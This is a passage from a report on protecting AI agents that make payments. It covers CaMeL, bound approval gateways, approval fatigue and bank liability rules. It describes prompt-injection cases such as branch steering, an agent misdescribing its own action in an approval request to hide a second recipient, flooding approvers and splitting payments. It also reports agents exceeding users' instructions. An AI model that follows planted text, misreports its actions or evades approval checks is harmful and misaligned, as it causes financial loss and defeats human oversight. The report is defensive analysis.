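Browser agents are much harder to protect this way. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. The privileged model can't see the screen, so the program it writes has to handle whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a page that fails to load. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 tool calls on AgentDojo. The adapted agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

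They also remained vulnerable to an attack that Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. For example, an attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent follows the branch of its own program that handles cookie notices and clicks the advertisement. CaMeL's policies are little help here because they can refer to the recipient of a payment, but the location of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do.

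A bank's own assistant, or an agent connected through the bank's official interface, can use named operations such as "send money", and a policy can check their details. A personal agent that works through the bank's website can only click and type. Personal agents would therefore be easier to protect if banks offered them an official interface, even a limited one.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues respond more broadly to the complaint about usefulness. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and suggest asking which narrower agents can do useful work safely. Banks and government offices are well placed to follow this advice, because a fairly short list of transactions covers most of what their customers want.

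No bank or agency appears to have reported using CaMeL in a live service as of early December 2026. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) called it an academic prototype and listed problems to solve before companies could rely on it, including that it trusts the user's initial request and does not check the agent's final answer. Products already in use tend to rely on human approval. For example, GitHub's programming assistant can read files on its own but asks the user before most other operations, according to Kolluri and colleagues.

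## Human confirmation of payments and other high-value actions

A confirmation step protects a payment only if the person sees the payment's true details and nothing can change them after approval. Banks faced both problems long before AI agents, when criminals began infecting customers' computers.

### Banking malware and dynamic linking

Zeus, a malware family that appeared around 2007, could alter a genuine bank page inside the victim's browser. The web address was correct because the page had come from the bank. When a customer entered a payment of €100 to a relative, malware of this type could send the bank an order for €5,000 to a stranger, then show the customer a page confirming the €100.

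An ordinary one-time code didn't prevent this, because it showed that the customer was present but wasn't tied to a particular payment. When the customer typed in the code to pay the relative, the malware could use it to pay the stranger.

European rules now require *dynamic linking* for remote payments. As *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) summarises the requirement, the approval code must match one amount and one payee, the payer must see both while approving, and changing either must invalidate the code. Typically, the bank or the customer's device calculates the code from the amount, the payee's account and a secret key. When the payment order arrives, the bank repeats the calculation with the order's details. If malware has changed the account since the customer approved, the results differ and the bank refuses the payment.

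Malware can also change the payment before the code is calculated. The code then matches the false payment, and only the customer can catch the change, by reading the amount and payee. Dynamic linking therefore protects against this attack only if those details appear on a screen that the malware doesn't control, such as one on a phone or card reader, and the customer checks them. If they appear only on the infected computer, the malware can show a payment of €100 to the relative while the code covers a payment of €5,000 to the stranger.

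A *bound approval* is valid only for the exact action shown to the person. It would protect a European customer from a hijacked agent in much the same way as it does from the Zeus banking malware, as long as the agent can't access the device that displays the payment. It doesn't protect someone who believes a false invoice, since the amount and payee on the screen would match the invoice.

### When the agent describes its own action

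Many agents write their own approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues at SportsVision AI give an example in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A hijacked agent adds a second recipient, and its approval request describes everything about the email except the second recipient.

The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers, and all 15 approved it. When the same models were shown a card that ordinary software had built from the actual email, with both recipients in the title, all 15 refused. A careful person would probably also have approved the first version, because it contained no sign of the second recipient. A request to pay a plumber's invoice could similarly give the right name and amount while the money went to another account.

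Kodathala and colleagues require that a hijacked agent be unable to produce an approval, and that the approval cover exactly the action that follows. They examined ten software kits for building agents and could test the second requirement in eight of them. In four of those eight, someone could change the action after it was approved.

Tying an approval to a specific payee doesn't help much if the user can't tell who the payee is. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, ties an approval to the payee's identifier, but its sample approval card displays a name the merchant chose, so two different payees can look the same. A company using the protocol can fix this by designing a card that lets users tell payees apart.

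### Building the card from the action

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU, for Agent Step-Up. It runs on a separate machine from the agent. Suppose the agent wants to pay a plumber $180:

1. The agent sends the payment request to the gateway and may add an explanation.
2. The gateway converts the request into a standard record of the operation, the amount, every recipient and all other details. A policy determines whether it allows the payment, refuses it or asks the user.
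3. If it has to ask, it stores the record and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user's phone opens a page that comes directly from the gateway. The page displays a card built from the stored record, with the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted.
5. If the user agrees, a passkey (a secret key held on the phone) signs a digital fingerprint of the record.
6. The gateway checks the signature and makes the stored payment once. If the agent now submits a different amount or account, the gateway refuses.

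The agent never handles the card or the signature. But the passkey signs the fingerprint without displaying the payment, so the user relies on the gateway's page to show the same payment the phone is signing. Dynamic linking depends on the same assumption about the screen. This is one of three explicit assumptions in a computer-checked proof of the design. The other two are that the user decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, and that only the user can register the first passkey.

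Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that most of these parts already existed. For example, Microsoft had published a similar bound approval design. The paper mainly adds a set of attacks on approvals and a comparison of how much each part of the defence helps.

### What the trials found

The researchers ran 27,108 scripted trials covering 28 attack scenarios and nine designs, from no approval to the full gateway. They also replayed 609 attack pairs from AgentDojo. Software simulated all the human approvers, with error rates the researchers chose.

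| What the agent or approver does | Attack success rate with a weaker approval | With ASU |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes the details after approval | 100% (approval not bound to an action) | 0% |
| The agent misdescribes the action, and the approver compares the card with the task | 54% (agent writes the card) | 3% |
| The agent misdescribes the action, and the approver believes its explanation | 54% (agent writes the card) | 54% |

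Binding gives the most dependable protection because the gateway only has to compare two records. The fall in the attack success rate from 54 to 3 percent is a best case, since the simulated approver compares details more reliably than any person. An approver who believed the agent's explanation got no benefit from the better card. Removing the explanation cut the rate for that approver to 5 percent, so a bank has good reason to leave it out.

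The confirmation card also has to show enough detail for the approver to recognize an attack. With an approver who overlooks some details, 20 percent of the AgentDojo attacks got through when the card showed only the payee and amount, compared with 6 percent with the full card. Dynamic linking covers payee and amount, the two details that matter most in a bank transfer, but other details matter in an email or a benefits form.

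A hijacked agent that sent many approval requests got one approved in 45 to 60 percent of trials, even though the gateway limited requests and locked the agent out after three refusals. Without those limits, flooding always worked. The limits don't solve the problem because the agent needs only one approval, and an approver who misses a false detail one time in five will approve at least one of three such requests 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.8³).

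The other negative result was that confirming on a phone had no measurable benefit. A confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer did equally well in 137 of 140 comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version let users tick "allow similar" to approve later actions in advance. That option had mixed effects. When the approver accepted 30 percent of requests without reading them, it raised the success rate of attempts to redirect a later message from 30 to 70 percent, because one careless approval covered several actions.

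The agent never took control of the computer's display in these experiments, so a separate screen could not have helped. The result shows that a second device is unnecessary when the first is trustworthy, but not that a bank can omit the second device when an agent may control the customer's computer.

### Approvals the agent can't give

Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) assume in *I-HITL* that the agent may control the whole computer. I-HITL stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning that nobody can take the approval away from the person. They prove that no approval procedure can guarantee this if every message between the person and the bank passes through the agent's computer. The bank can't tell the person and the agent apart, because the agent can see whatever the person sees and send whatever the person would have sent. For example, a passcode sent to an inbox that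 the agent can read doesn't prove that a person approved.

The remedy is a trusted device outside the agent's control. The device needs a link to the person that the agent either can't fake or can't read, and a similar link to the bank. The bank must also be able to verify that the approval key is inside the device, for example through a certificate from the manufacturer.

Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish a weak form of protection, which works if the person is honest, from a strong form, which also stops the person from deliberately handing their approvals over to the agent. A bank might want the strong form because a customer could otherwise let an agent approve everything and later deny responsibility. This could affect who pays when a customer has approved a fraudulent transaction.

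| Device | Protection |
|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a device with its own screen that banks issue to customers | Strong |
| Ledger hardware wallet with the researchers' app | Strong |
| Phone with the researchers' app, Countersign | Strong |
| Card reader used with a bank card | Weak |
| Security key without a screen | Neither |
| Ordinary login-approval app | Neither |
| Code from an authenticator app, text message or email | Neither |

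A security key is not enough to confirm a payment, because the agent could show one payment on the computer while the person's touch on the key approves another. Ordinary login-approval apps also have gaps, since some accept a touchscreen tap that other software can imitate, and many fall back on text messages if the main method fails.

Countersign displays the action on the phone and requires a fingerprint or face scan for each approval. The sensor sends its reading to secure hardware, so an agent running on the phone can't fake the scan. The researchers tested the app on an Android phone and an iPhone. On the iPhone, the strong guarantee holds only if nobody has tampered with the operating system. Someone who loses the phone has to register a new one. There is no way to copy the key, because the owner could then also give it to an agent.

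The safeguards a bank needs depend on the agent. For the bank's own assistant, the app can display the confirmation, and the bank can prevent the model from pressing the button. A personal agent in the customer's browser can click "confirm" as easily as "pay", so the approval should happen on another device, or at least through a sensor that the agent can't operate.

### How often people approve without checking

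Breckenridge and colleagues deliberately do not address whether people read what they approve. But when approval requests are frequent, many users develop *approval fatigue* and "stop paying close attention to what they're approving", according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test, which used the company's programming agent, Claude Code. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command in place of a normal approval request, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automatic check caught 89 percent of the same commands.

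Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A computer command is harder to judge than a payment with a name and an amount. The effect of long sessions is more likely to carry over to payments, because testers gave the same kind of request less attention as the number of requests grew.

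In normal use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, which doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do refuse when they are asked less often and about the whole task.

Programmers seem to know that they don't always check permission requests. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 percent of software practitioners believed that they read these requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval request didn't make the effect clear.

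In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The study did not involve prompt injection, and the assistant's requests described each action truthfully.

Participants who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and allowed 40 percent of the unrequested ones. Some of these approvals were reasonable. For instance, most participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. Without that action, the share falls to 32 percent. About a third let the assistant buy a $25 lounge pass, and a similar share let it read recent bank transactions.

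Another group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They received an average of 11 confirmation requests, compared with 18 for the first group, but they stopped only 40 percent of the actions they hadn't asked for, while the first group stopped 60 percent. So a bank can't assume that customers will check more carefully just because it asks them less often. Yan concludes that "ask" postpones a decision that the person could have made in advance.

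In the earlier worked example, people were assumed to wrongly approve 1 in 20 malicious payments. If they approved about a third, as with the lounge pass, the attacker would expect to take about 3 cents per agent, more than the 2 cents it cost to reach one.

### When browser agents ask

Google's Chrome agent has the most detailed published rules. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may hand control to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it submits a web form, sends a message or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data.

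Parker explains that Chrome checks banking sites against a fixed list, which planted text can't influence. Before a payment, however, the agent "will try to pause", so this protection depends on the system recognising that a payment is about to happen. The site check is more reliable, but it comes too early for the user to know what the agent will do there.

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, also asks before opening financial sites, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Since at least November 2026, the main version of its side panel has defaulted to automatic approval, in which software screens each action and pauses only when it finds a risk. Anthropic strongly advises against using the agent to manage financial accounts. An August version of the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibited purchases in every mode, even if the user had switched off all approvals.

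OpenAI took a third approach with its Atlas browser. At launch, the browser's agent paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. The company's separate ChatGPT agent had a similar "watch mode" and asked for confirmation before high-impact actions, but OpenAI has since withdrawn that agent (OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to newer products).

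Handing the final step to the user, as Chrome may do, has an advantage over asking for a "yes" in the chat, because the user sees the bank's own page instead of the agent's description and the bank's usual checks still apply. But the agent may have filled in the payee and amount, so the user has to check those before confirming.

Companies are relying more on automatic checks. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would use one by default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The evidence supports relying on these checks for routine actions. Besides the 89 percent result, an outside company made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models with the automatic check, and none succeeded. In Chrome, a separate model performs a comparable check. It receives only a description of the proposed action and no web content, so a page can't influence it directly.

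An automatic approver needs accurate information as much as a person does. The 15 models in Kodathala and colleagues' study caught 30 percent of attacks when they read the agent's descriptions and 98 percent when they read the gateway's cards. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Only people know some facts, such as whether a plumber came to the house last week, so it makes sense to save their attention for questions that depend on those facts.

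### What a review costs

Human review of very small payments costs more than it can save. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) used payment data from a live system to study agents that buy online services automatically. The median payment was $0.007, and they assumed that a human review costs $1, about 143 times as much. Reviewing a payment of that size would therefore lose more than 99 cents even if the payment were fraudulent and the reviewer caught it.

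The exact price of a review hardly matters for payments this small. Srivastava and Paul used software to choose which payments a person should examine, and counted the cost of both the reviews and the fraud that the software missed. The total was 7.2 times the value of the payments at $1 per review, and 1.3 times at 10 cents. For larger payments, the ratio fell. With $1 reviews, the total cost was close to the value of the payments when the median payment was about 5 cents, and about a fifth of it when the median was $5. The figure of 143 is therefore an argument against reviewing micropayments, not ordinary bills. It also comes from a narrow sample, in which one agent made about 82 percent of the payments.

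A small calculation shows when an ordinary payment is worth checking. Review saves money if

**q × d × u × V > r**

Here *q* is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, *d* is the share of fraudulent payments the reviewer catches, *u* is the share of the loss nobody could recover later, *V* is the amount, and *r* is the cost of the review.

The following values are invented, apart from the $1 review. The example assumes that reviewers catch half of the fraudulent payments, and that fraud accounts for 1 in 1,000 payments to new payees but only 1 in 100,000 to payees the customer has already saved. The last column assumes the customer looks at the payment for eight seconds, which costs 5 cents if their time is worth $22.50 an hour.

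| Payment | Share of loss that is permanent | Smallest amount worth a $1 review | Smallest amount worth a 5-cent glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New payee, irreversible | 100% | $2,000 | $100 |
| New payee, bank usually recovers the money | 10% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Saved payee, irreversible | 100% | $200,000 | $10,000 |

The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. A company that pays many invoices may face a much higher risk of fraud, which would make smaller payments worth checking. The calculation also treats each review as independent, but every extra request probably makes people less attentive to the next, which is a reason to set the thresholds somewhat higher than the formula gives.

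### Which actions merit review

Under the formula, review is most useful for payments that are large, irreversible or to a new payee, especially those with more than one of these features. A monthly electricity bill paid to a saved account rarely needs human review, while a first payment of $3,000 in cryptocurrency almost certainly does. For a new payee, the card should state that the customer has never paid this account, because few people can recognise a wrong account number by sight. If the number came from an invoice, the customer or company should check it against an earlier bill or call the supplier on a known number. CaMeL's value tracking could automatically identify account numbers that came from invoices.

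Payments too small to trigger human review need a limit on their combined total. In Kodathala and colleagues' trials, splitting a large payment into pieces below the review threshold worked every time when the gateway had no such limit, and never when it did. Srivastava and Paul similarly suggest that a person review an agent's overall activity once there is enough evidence to justify the effort.

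A change that makes later payments easier should require the same human confirmation as a large payment, even though it moves no money. Examples are saving a new payee, raising the agent's own spending limit and changing the phone number that receives approval requests. If an agent could make these changes unsupervised, a hijacker could first remove the need for review and then send money.

Kodathala and colleagues' simulation of approval fatigue gives some support for requiring confirmation selectively. Attacks succeeded in 62 percent of sessions when the gateway required confirmation for no actions, 35 percent when it required it for every action, and 31 percent when it required it only for amounts and new payees. This ranking changed under a different assumed level of fatigue. Under the selective policy, 25 of the 31 percentage points came from actions allowed without confirmation. A bank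 that requires confirmation only for payments therefore needs other controls on actions such as sending a customer's data to someone else.

Legal declarations, such as tax returns and benefits claims, merit review by the user regardless of the sum involved, because the person who signs one vouches for every figure the agent entered and is often the only one who knows whether the answers are right. Chrome's general rule of asking before it submits a form is a sensible minimum, but a "submit" button doesn't show the user what the agent has declared.

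A bound approval for a declaration would cover the complete form, so the agent couldn't change an answer after the person agreed. Few people will reread 60 answers, so the approval card should start with the answers that differ from last year's form, those the agent took from a document, and any change to the account or address where the agency sends money. If the agent entered an income of $14,000 and last year's was $41,000, the person should see both figures side by side before signing.

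## US banks' restrictions on customers' agents, and who bears the loss

A customer who gives an agent their bank password bypasses many of these safeguards. In autumn 2026, large US banks responded with warnings, technical blocks and new contract terms, which mostly concern who pays when something goes wrong.

### September to December 2026

In September, six major banks warned that AI shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). State attorneys general were meanwhile urging Congress to act on AI in finance. Federal banking agencies had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*), so banks had little official direction.

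Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, published by the news site Axios on 22 October, that major US banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts. The sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. In most cases the customer had shared a login with the agent, which breaks most banks' rules even with the customer's consent. Some banks had also seen agents contact call centres or appear to act independently of their users' instructions.

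Mills did not attribute any of this to prompt injection. An agent that seems to exceed its instructions may have been hijacked, may have misunderstood a request, or may be following a broad instruction the customer has forgotten. The bank sees what the agent did but usually has no record of what the customer asked for.

Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The block may have been a precaution. The bank may also not count an agent as rogue if a customer gave it access.

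Six days later, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) covered that bank's warning about agents. Citi and Wells Fargo followed with new account terms in November. PNC and Citizens have also changed theirs, according to *Banks warn customers* (Mark, 2026), a blog post that links to a TechCrunch report. On 7 December, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents were unfair.

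### What the account terms say

Citi (2026) added a section on outside agents to its online user agreement in November. It cautions customers against using such agents but does not forbid them from doing so. If a customer gives an agent access, Citi will consider everything the agent does authorised, even if it conflicts with the customer's instructions. The same applies if the login leaks from the agent to somebody else. The sentence on agents that make errors or exceed their authority makes an exception for "applicable law", but the sentence on leaked logins does not.

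Wells Fargo's terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests from an agent "may be treated" as if they came from the customer. The agreement itself is firmer, stating that an agent's transactions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, 2026).

JPMorgan Chase had similar terms well before the November headlines. The 18 March version of its *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) states that the bank will treat an agent's actions as evidence of the customer's authorisation and has no duty to investigate them. A customer who withdraws consent must keep proof of the withdrawal and produce it if the bank asks.

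All three banks reserve the right to block agents. Citi and JPMorgan Chase also define an agent broadly, as software that takes "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or non-autonomous action" on someone's behalf. Read literally, this covers a budgeting app that only does what its user tells it to. The terms could therefore affect people who have never used an AI agent, though the broad definition may just be careful drafting.

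### Customer, agent or hijacked agent

Mills reports that many banks can't determine whether a customer directed an agent's activity. To detect stolen passwords, banks check whether the browser and device are familiar, and some measure how a person types. These checks can reveal an agent running on a distant server, though it may look much like a thief. An agent in the customer's own browser is harder to spot because it uses the customer's usual device and internet connection.

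A hijack makes the problem worse, because the software and the login stay the same:

| What the bank can check | Customer | Customer's agent | The same agent after a hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Device, if the agent uses the customer's browser | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Typing and mouse movements | Human | May look automated | May look automated |
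| Payee | Usually familiar | Usually familiar | Often new |

The payment itself is the only useful sign that an agent has been hijacked, so a bank can look for hijacks as it looks for other fraud, by holding unusual payments to new payees. The bank can't see the malicious text if the agent read it on another website. If the text was in a payment note, the bank has it on file but still doesn't know that the agent obeyed it.

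Read-only access would leave the bank with less to work out. Most banks have authorised it or are moving towards it, according to Mills, and they already allow it for budgeting apps such as Quicken. It prevents even a hijacked agent from making payments, though the agent could still leak information. Customers can also withdraw one company's access without changing their password. For example, Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* cover what an outside company may receive and how to end the connection.

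For payments, banks would need a registered identity for each agent. The developer would register with the bank or a payment network, and the agent would sign each request with a key that only it holds. A bank could then tell the agent from the customer, set a lower spending limit for it, and block it without blocking the customer. If many customers of one agent reported strange payments, the bank could suspend that agent for everyone and alert the developer.

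Registration would not show whether an agent had been hijacked, since it would still sign with the same key. Registration also works only if customers choose registered agents. They have little reason to under the new terms, which make the customer responsible for the agent's actions whether or not the agent is registered.

### Signed mandates for card payments

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a panel at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper had authorised. Payment networks are trying to supply a record of that authorisation.

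Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved agents make card transactions, as American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* notes. The agent pays with a token in place of the card number. Mastercard has also worked with Google on a companion specification, Verifiable Intent, which records the customer's instructions in a signed *mandate*. In outline, a purchase goes like this:

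1. The customer sets the conditions, for example running shoes for no more than $150, and approves them on their own device. The approval produces a digital signature.
2. The agent finds a pair for $140 and signs the details of that purchase with its own key.
3. The merchant, the network or the bank checks both signatures, and checks that the purchase meets the conditions.
4. If the customer later disputes the payment, the bank can compare it with the mandate.

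This would stop a hijacked agent from spending $5,000 or altering the mandate. It would also settle some disputes quickly. If the mandate allowed $150 and the charge was $400, the customer clearly didn't authorise it.

A valid signature proves that someone used the right key and that nobody has changed the signed text since. It doesn't prove that the agent chose the shop without being manipulated, or that the customer understood the conditions. Planted text could steer the agent to a dishonest seller whose $149 shoes never arrive, and every check would still pass. A hijacker can do more within a broad mandate, and customers who want to save time will tend to sign one. An approval bound to the exact purchase leaves a hijacker less room, but the agent has to wait for the customer to give it.

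Signed mandates may even weaken a customer's position after a hijack, because the bank can show a signature that covers the fraudulent purchase instead of having to argue with the customer about what the customer wanted.

### The US rule on unauthorised transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation E, cover electronic payments from personal accounts. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised transfers. After that the limit rises to $500, and there is no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote their PIN on the card.

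Who bears the loss therefore depends on whether the transfer was "unauthorised". Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer initiated, without actual authority, and from which the customer received no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave a means of access to the account, such as a card or password, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer allowed. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who takes more than the customer agreed to, in which case the customer bears the whole loss.

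The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, relies on this exception when it warns that the limit on customers' liability may not apply when agents are involved. *AI in banking*, by the banking software company Backbase, points out that the people who wrote the rule assumed a human would authorise every transaction.

The Act also prevents customers from signing away their rights under it, and it requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. So the new account terms can't turn an unauthorised transfer into an authorised one. But if the exception for shared access already covers agents, the terms remove no rights and only describe the existing law. Mark is right that the conflict between the terms and Regulation E is unsettled.

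### One hijacked payment

Suppose a customer gives an agent the password to a personal checking account and asks it to pay a plumber. The invoice contains malicious text that makes the agent send $1,200 to a thief. The customer notices the next morning and calls the bank.

| Question under Regulation E | Answer | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover this payment? | Yes. It is an electronic transfer from a personal account. | Yes |
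| Did the customer benefit? | No. The plumber is still unpaid. | Yes |
| Did the customer share a means of access? | Yes, the password. | Yes |
| Did the customer share it with a "person"? | Software is neither a human being nor an organisation. The developer is an organisation, but it may never have held the password. | No |
| Who initiated the payment? | The customer, the developer or the thief. | No |
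| Can the bank's terms decide the matter? | They can't remove a right under the Act. How much weight they carry as evidence of authority is unclear. | Partly |

If a court treats the agent as the customer's tool, like a browser, the customer initiated the payment and loses $1,200. The customer also loses $1,200 if the court treats the developer as someone the customer gave the password to. If the court decides that the thief initiated the payment by taking control of the agent, the customer loses at most $50, because the customer never gave the thief anything.

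Banks can compare the agent to a relative who has the customer's password and permission to pay bills, and who falls for a false invoice. Regulation E leaves that loss with the customer. Customers can compare the agent to a computer infected with malware such as Zeus. The customer chose to use the computer, but a payment made by a criminal who controls it is unauthorised.

The comparison with malware seems better when malicious text makes the agent do something unrelated to its task, such as sending a second payment to a stranger. If the agent instead pays a convincing false bill, the comparison with a relative seems better, because a person might have made the same mistake. A customer who is tricked into sending the money personally generally has no claim under Regulation E. Who bears the loss may therefore depend on how the attack worked, which neither the bank nor the customer can easily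 show.

The bank normally has ten business days to investigate and reach a decision, but it can take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money.

The case is easier if planted text makes the agent reveal the password and a thief then logs in, because the thief made the transfer and the customer never gave the thief access. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised when a criminal obtained the password by fraud. Citi says it will treat such transfers as authorised, and this is the part of its new terms most likely to fail in court, unless the court decides that by sharing the password with the agent, the customer also gave access to everyone the agent passed it to.

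Under the exception, customers remain liable for anyone they have shared access with until they notify the bank. Deleting the agent or closing the account with its developer doesn't end that liability.

Companies have less protection than consumers, because Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. State commercial law generally lets a bank treat a payment as the company's own if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. A company can avoid the loss if it shows that the fraud didn't come through anyone it had entrusted with payments or any source it controlled. That would be hard to show if the company's own agent had been hijacked.

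Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Arbitration may delay clear answers about how the law applies. JPMorgan Chase's agreement, for example, sends most disputes about its digital services to private arbitration, one customer at a time, unless the customer opts out within 60 days, and arbitrators' decisions don't bind other customers or banks.

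### The right to share account data

A separate US law, Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, requires banks to give customers their account data on request. The Act's definition of a consumer includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress meant human and corporate agents, and it is debatable whether a company that runs an AI agent qualifies.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued detailed rules under Section 1033 in 2024. Banks sued, the bureau decided to reconsider the rules, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing them during the review. Much data sharing depends on private contracts instead. When JPMorgan Chase extended its agreement with Plaid, Plaid's chief operating officer said that consumers should have the right to access and share their own financial data. That position is easier to defend under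 Section 1033 than a demand for payment access, because the section doesn't require banks to let anyone else move a customer's money.

A bank that blocks all agents, including ones that only read, is therefore on weaker legal ground than one that blocks payments.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a bank must let a licensed outside company read a customer's account or start a payment if the customer agrees. The company identifies itself to the bank with a digital certificate, so the EU already has something like a registered identity for companies, though not for individual agents.

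The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If a licensed payment company was responsible, the bank refunds the customer first and then claims the money from that company. In the plumber example, the developer could end up paying, which the US banks' terms don't provide for. The customer bears at most €50 of the loss, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank might argue that giving a password to an unlicensed agent is gross negligence, and no clear rule settles whether it is.

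Dynamic linking makes a hijack less likely to succeed in Europe, but a customer who approves a payment to the thief's account without noticing has probably authorised it. In November 2025, EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on a regulation that would extend refunds to some victims of deception. The refunds would mainly cover people tricked by criminals posing as their bank, which is not a close match for a customer whose agent was hijacked.

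The United Kingdom kept similar rules on unauthorised payments after leaving the EU, with a limit of £35. Since October 2024 it has also required banks to reimburse most consumers who are deceived into *authorising* a domestic bank transfer to a criminal, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A British customer might therefore get the $1,200 back whether or not the payment counts as authorised. But the reimbursement rule requires that the consumer was deceived, so it doesn't cover a payment that counts as authorised when the criminal deceived only the agent. Gross negligence by the customer can also defeat a claim under either rule.

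### The case for blocking agents, and the case against

Banks have good reason to be cautious, because they often can't get the money back. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* describes an instant bill payment service that allows payments of up to $50,000. The money usually arrives within seconds, the customer can't cancel the payment, and the recipient doesn't have to return it. Chris Ward of the bank Truist told the panel covered by American Banker that banks have to stop every fraudulent transaction, while fraudsters need only one to succeed. Test results for current agents also support the banks' caution, as does Anthropic's advice against using its browser agent to manage financial accounts.

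Blocking agents also protects customers from a risk they probably don't understand. Few people who share a password with an agent will have read the terms that make them responsible for what it does.

Customers also have a case for using agents, since an agent that can pay bills may greatly help someone who finds a bank's website hard to use because of age or disability. Bank executives told Mills they recognise that customers will want agents and that a compromise is necessary. In a Darwinium survey of 500 fraud, risk and security leaders, 55 percent said they had already seen legitimate agent activity connected with customers' accounts (Digital Transactions, 2026). The same article suggests that agents may become another way to reach a bank, like the browsers and phones customers already choose.

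A complete ban could also make agents harder to detect. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* treat using an AI agent designed to get around the bank's restrictions as unauthorised entry, but a customer who depends on an agent may still look for one that passes as human. The bank then could not set a lower limit for that agent.

Developers object that nobody has written rules for agents that act alone. Chandler Fang, who founded the agent-payments company T54, told Fortune (2026) that the financial system can only pass all liability back to a human. Fang has a product to promote, but the banks' terms support his claim. Developers get no reward under these terms for building a safer agent, because their customers face the same liability as a careless competitor's customers.

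Advocates of competition worry that banks will use security as a reason to keep rivals out. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that several of the largest US banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Citi's section on agents exempts tools that Citi provides. One innocent explanation is that a bank can inspect and limit its own assistant. But bunq's case shows that a bank's assistant can be hijacked too, so a rule based on who made the agent is a poor substitute for one based on what the agent can do.

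Consumer advocates focus on who bears the loss rather than whether agents get access. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* holds that existing consumer protection laws apply fully to AI. On that view, a bank may refuse an agent, but if it accepts the agent's payments, it may not deny the customer the protection that would cover any other fraud.

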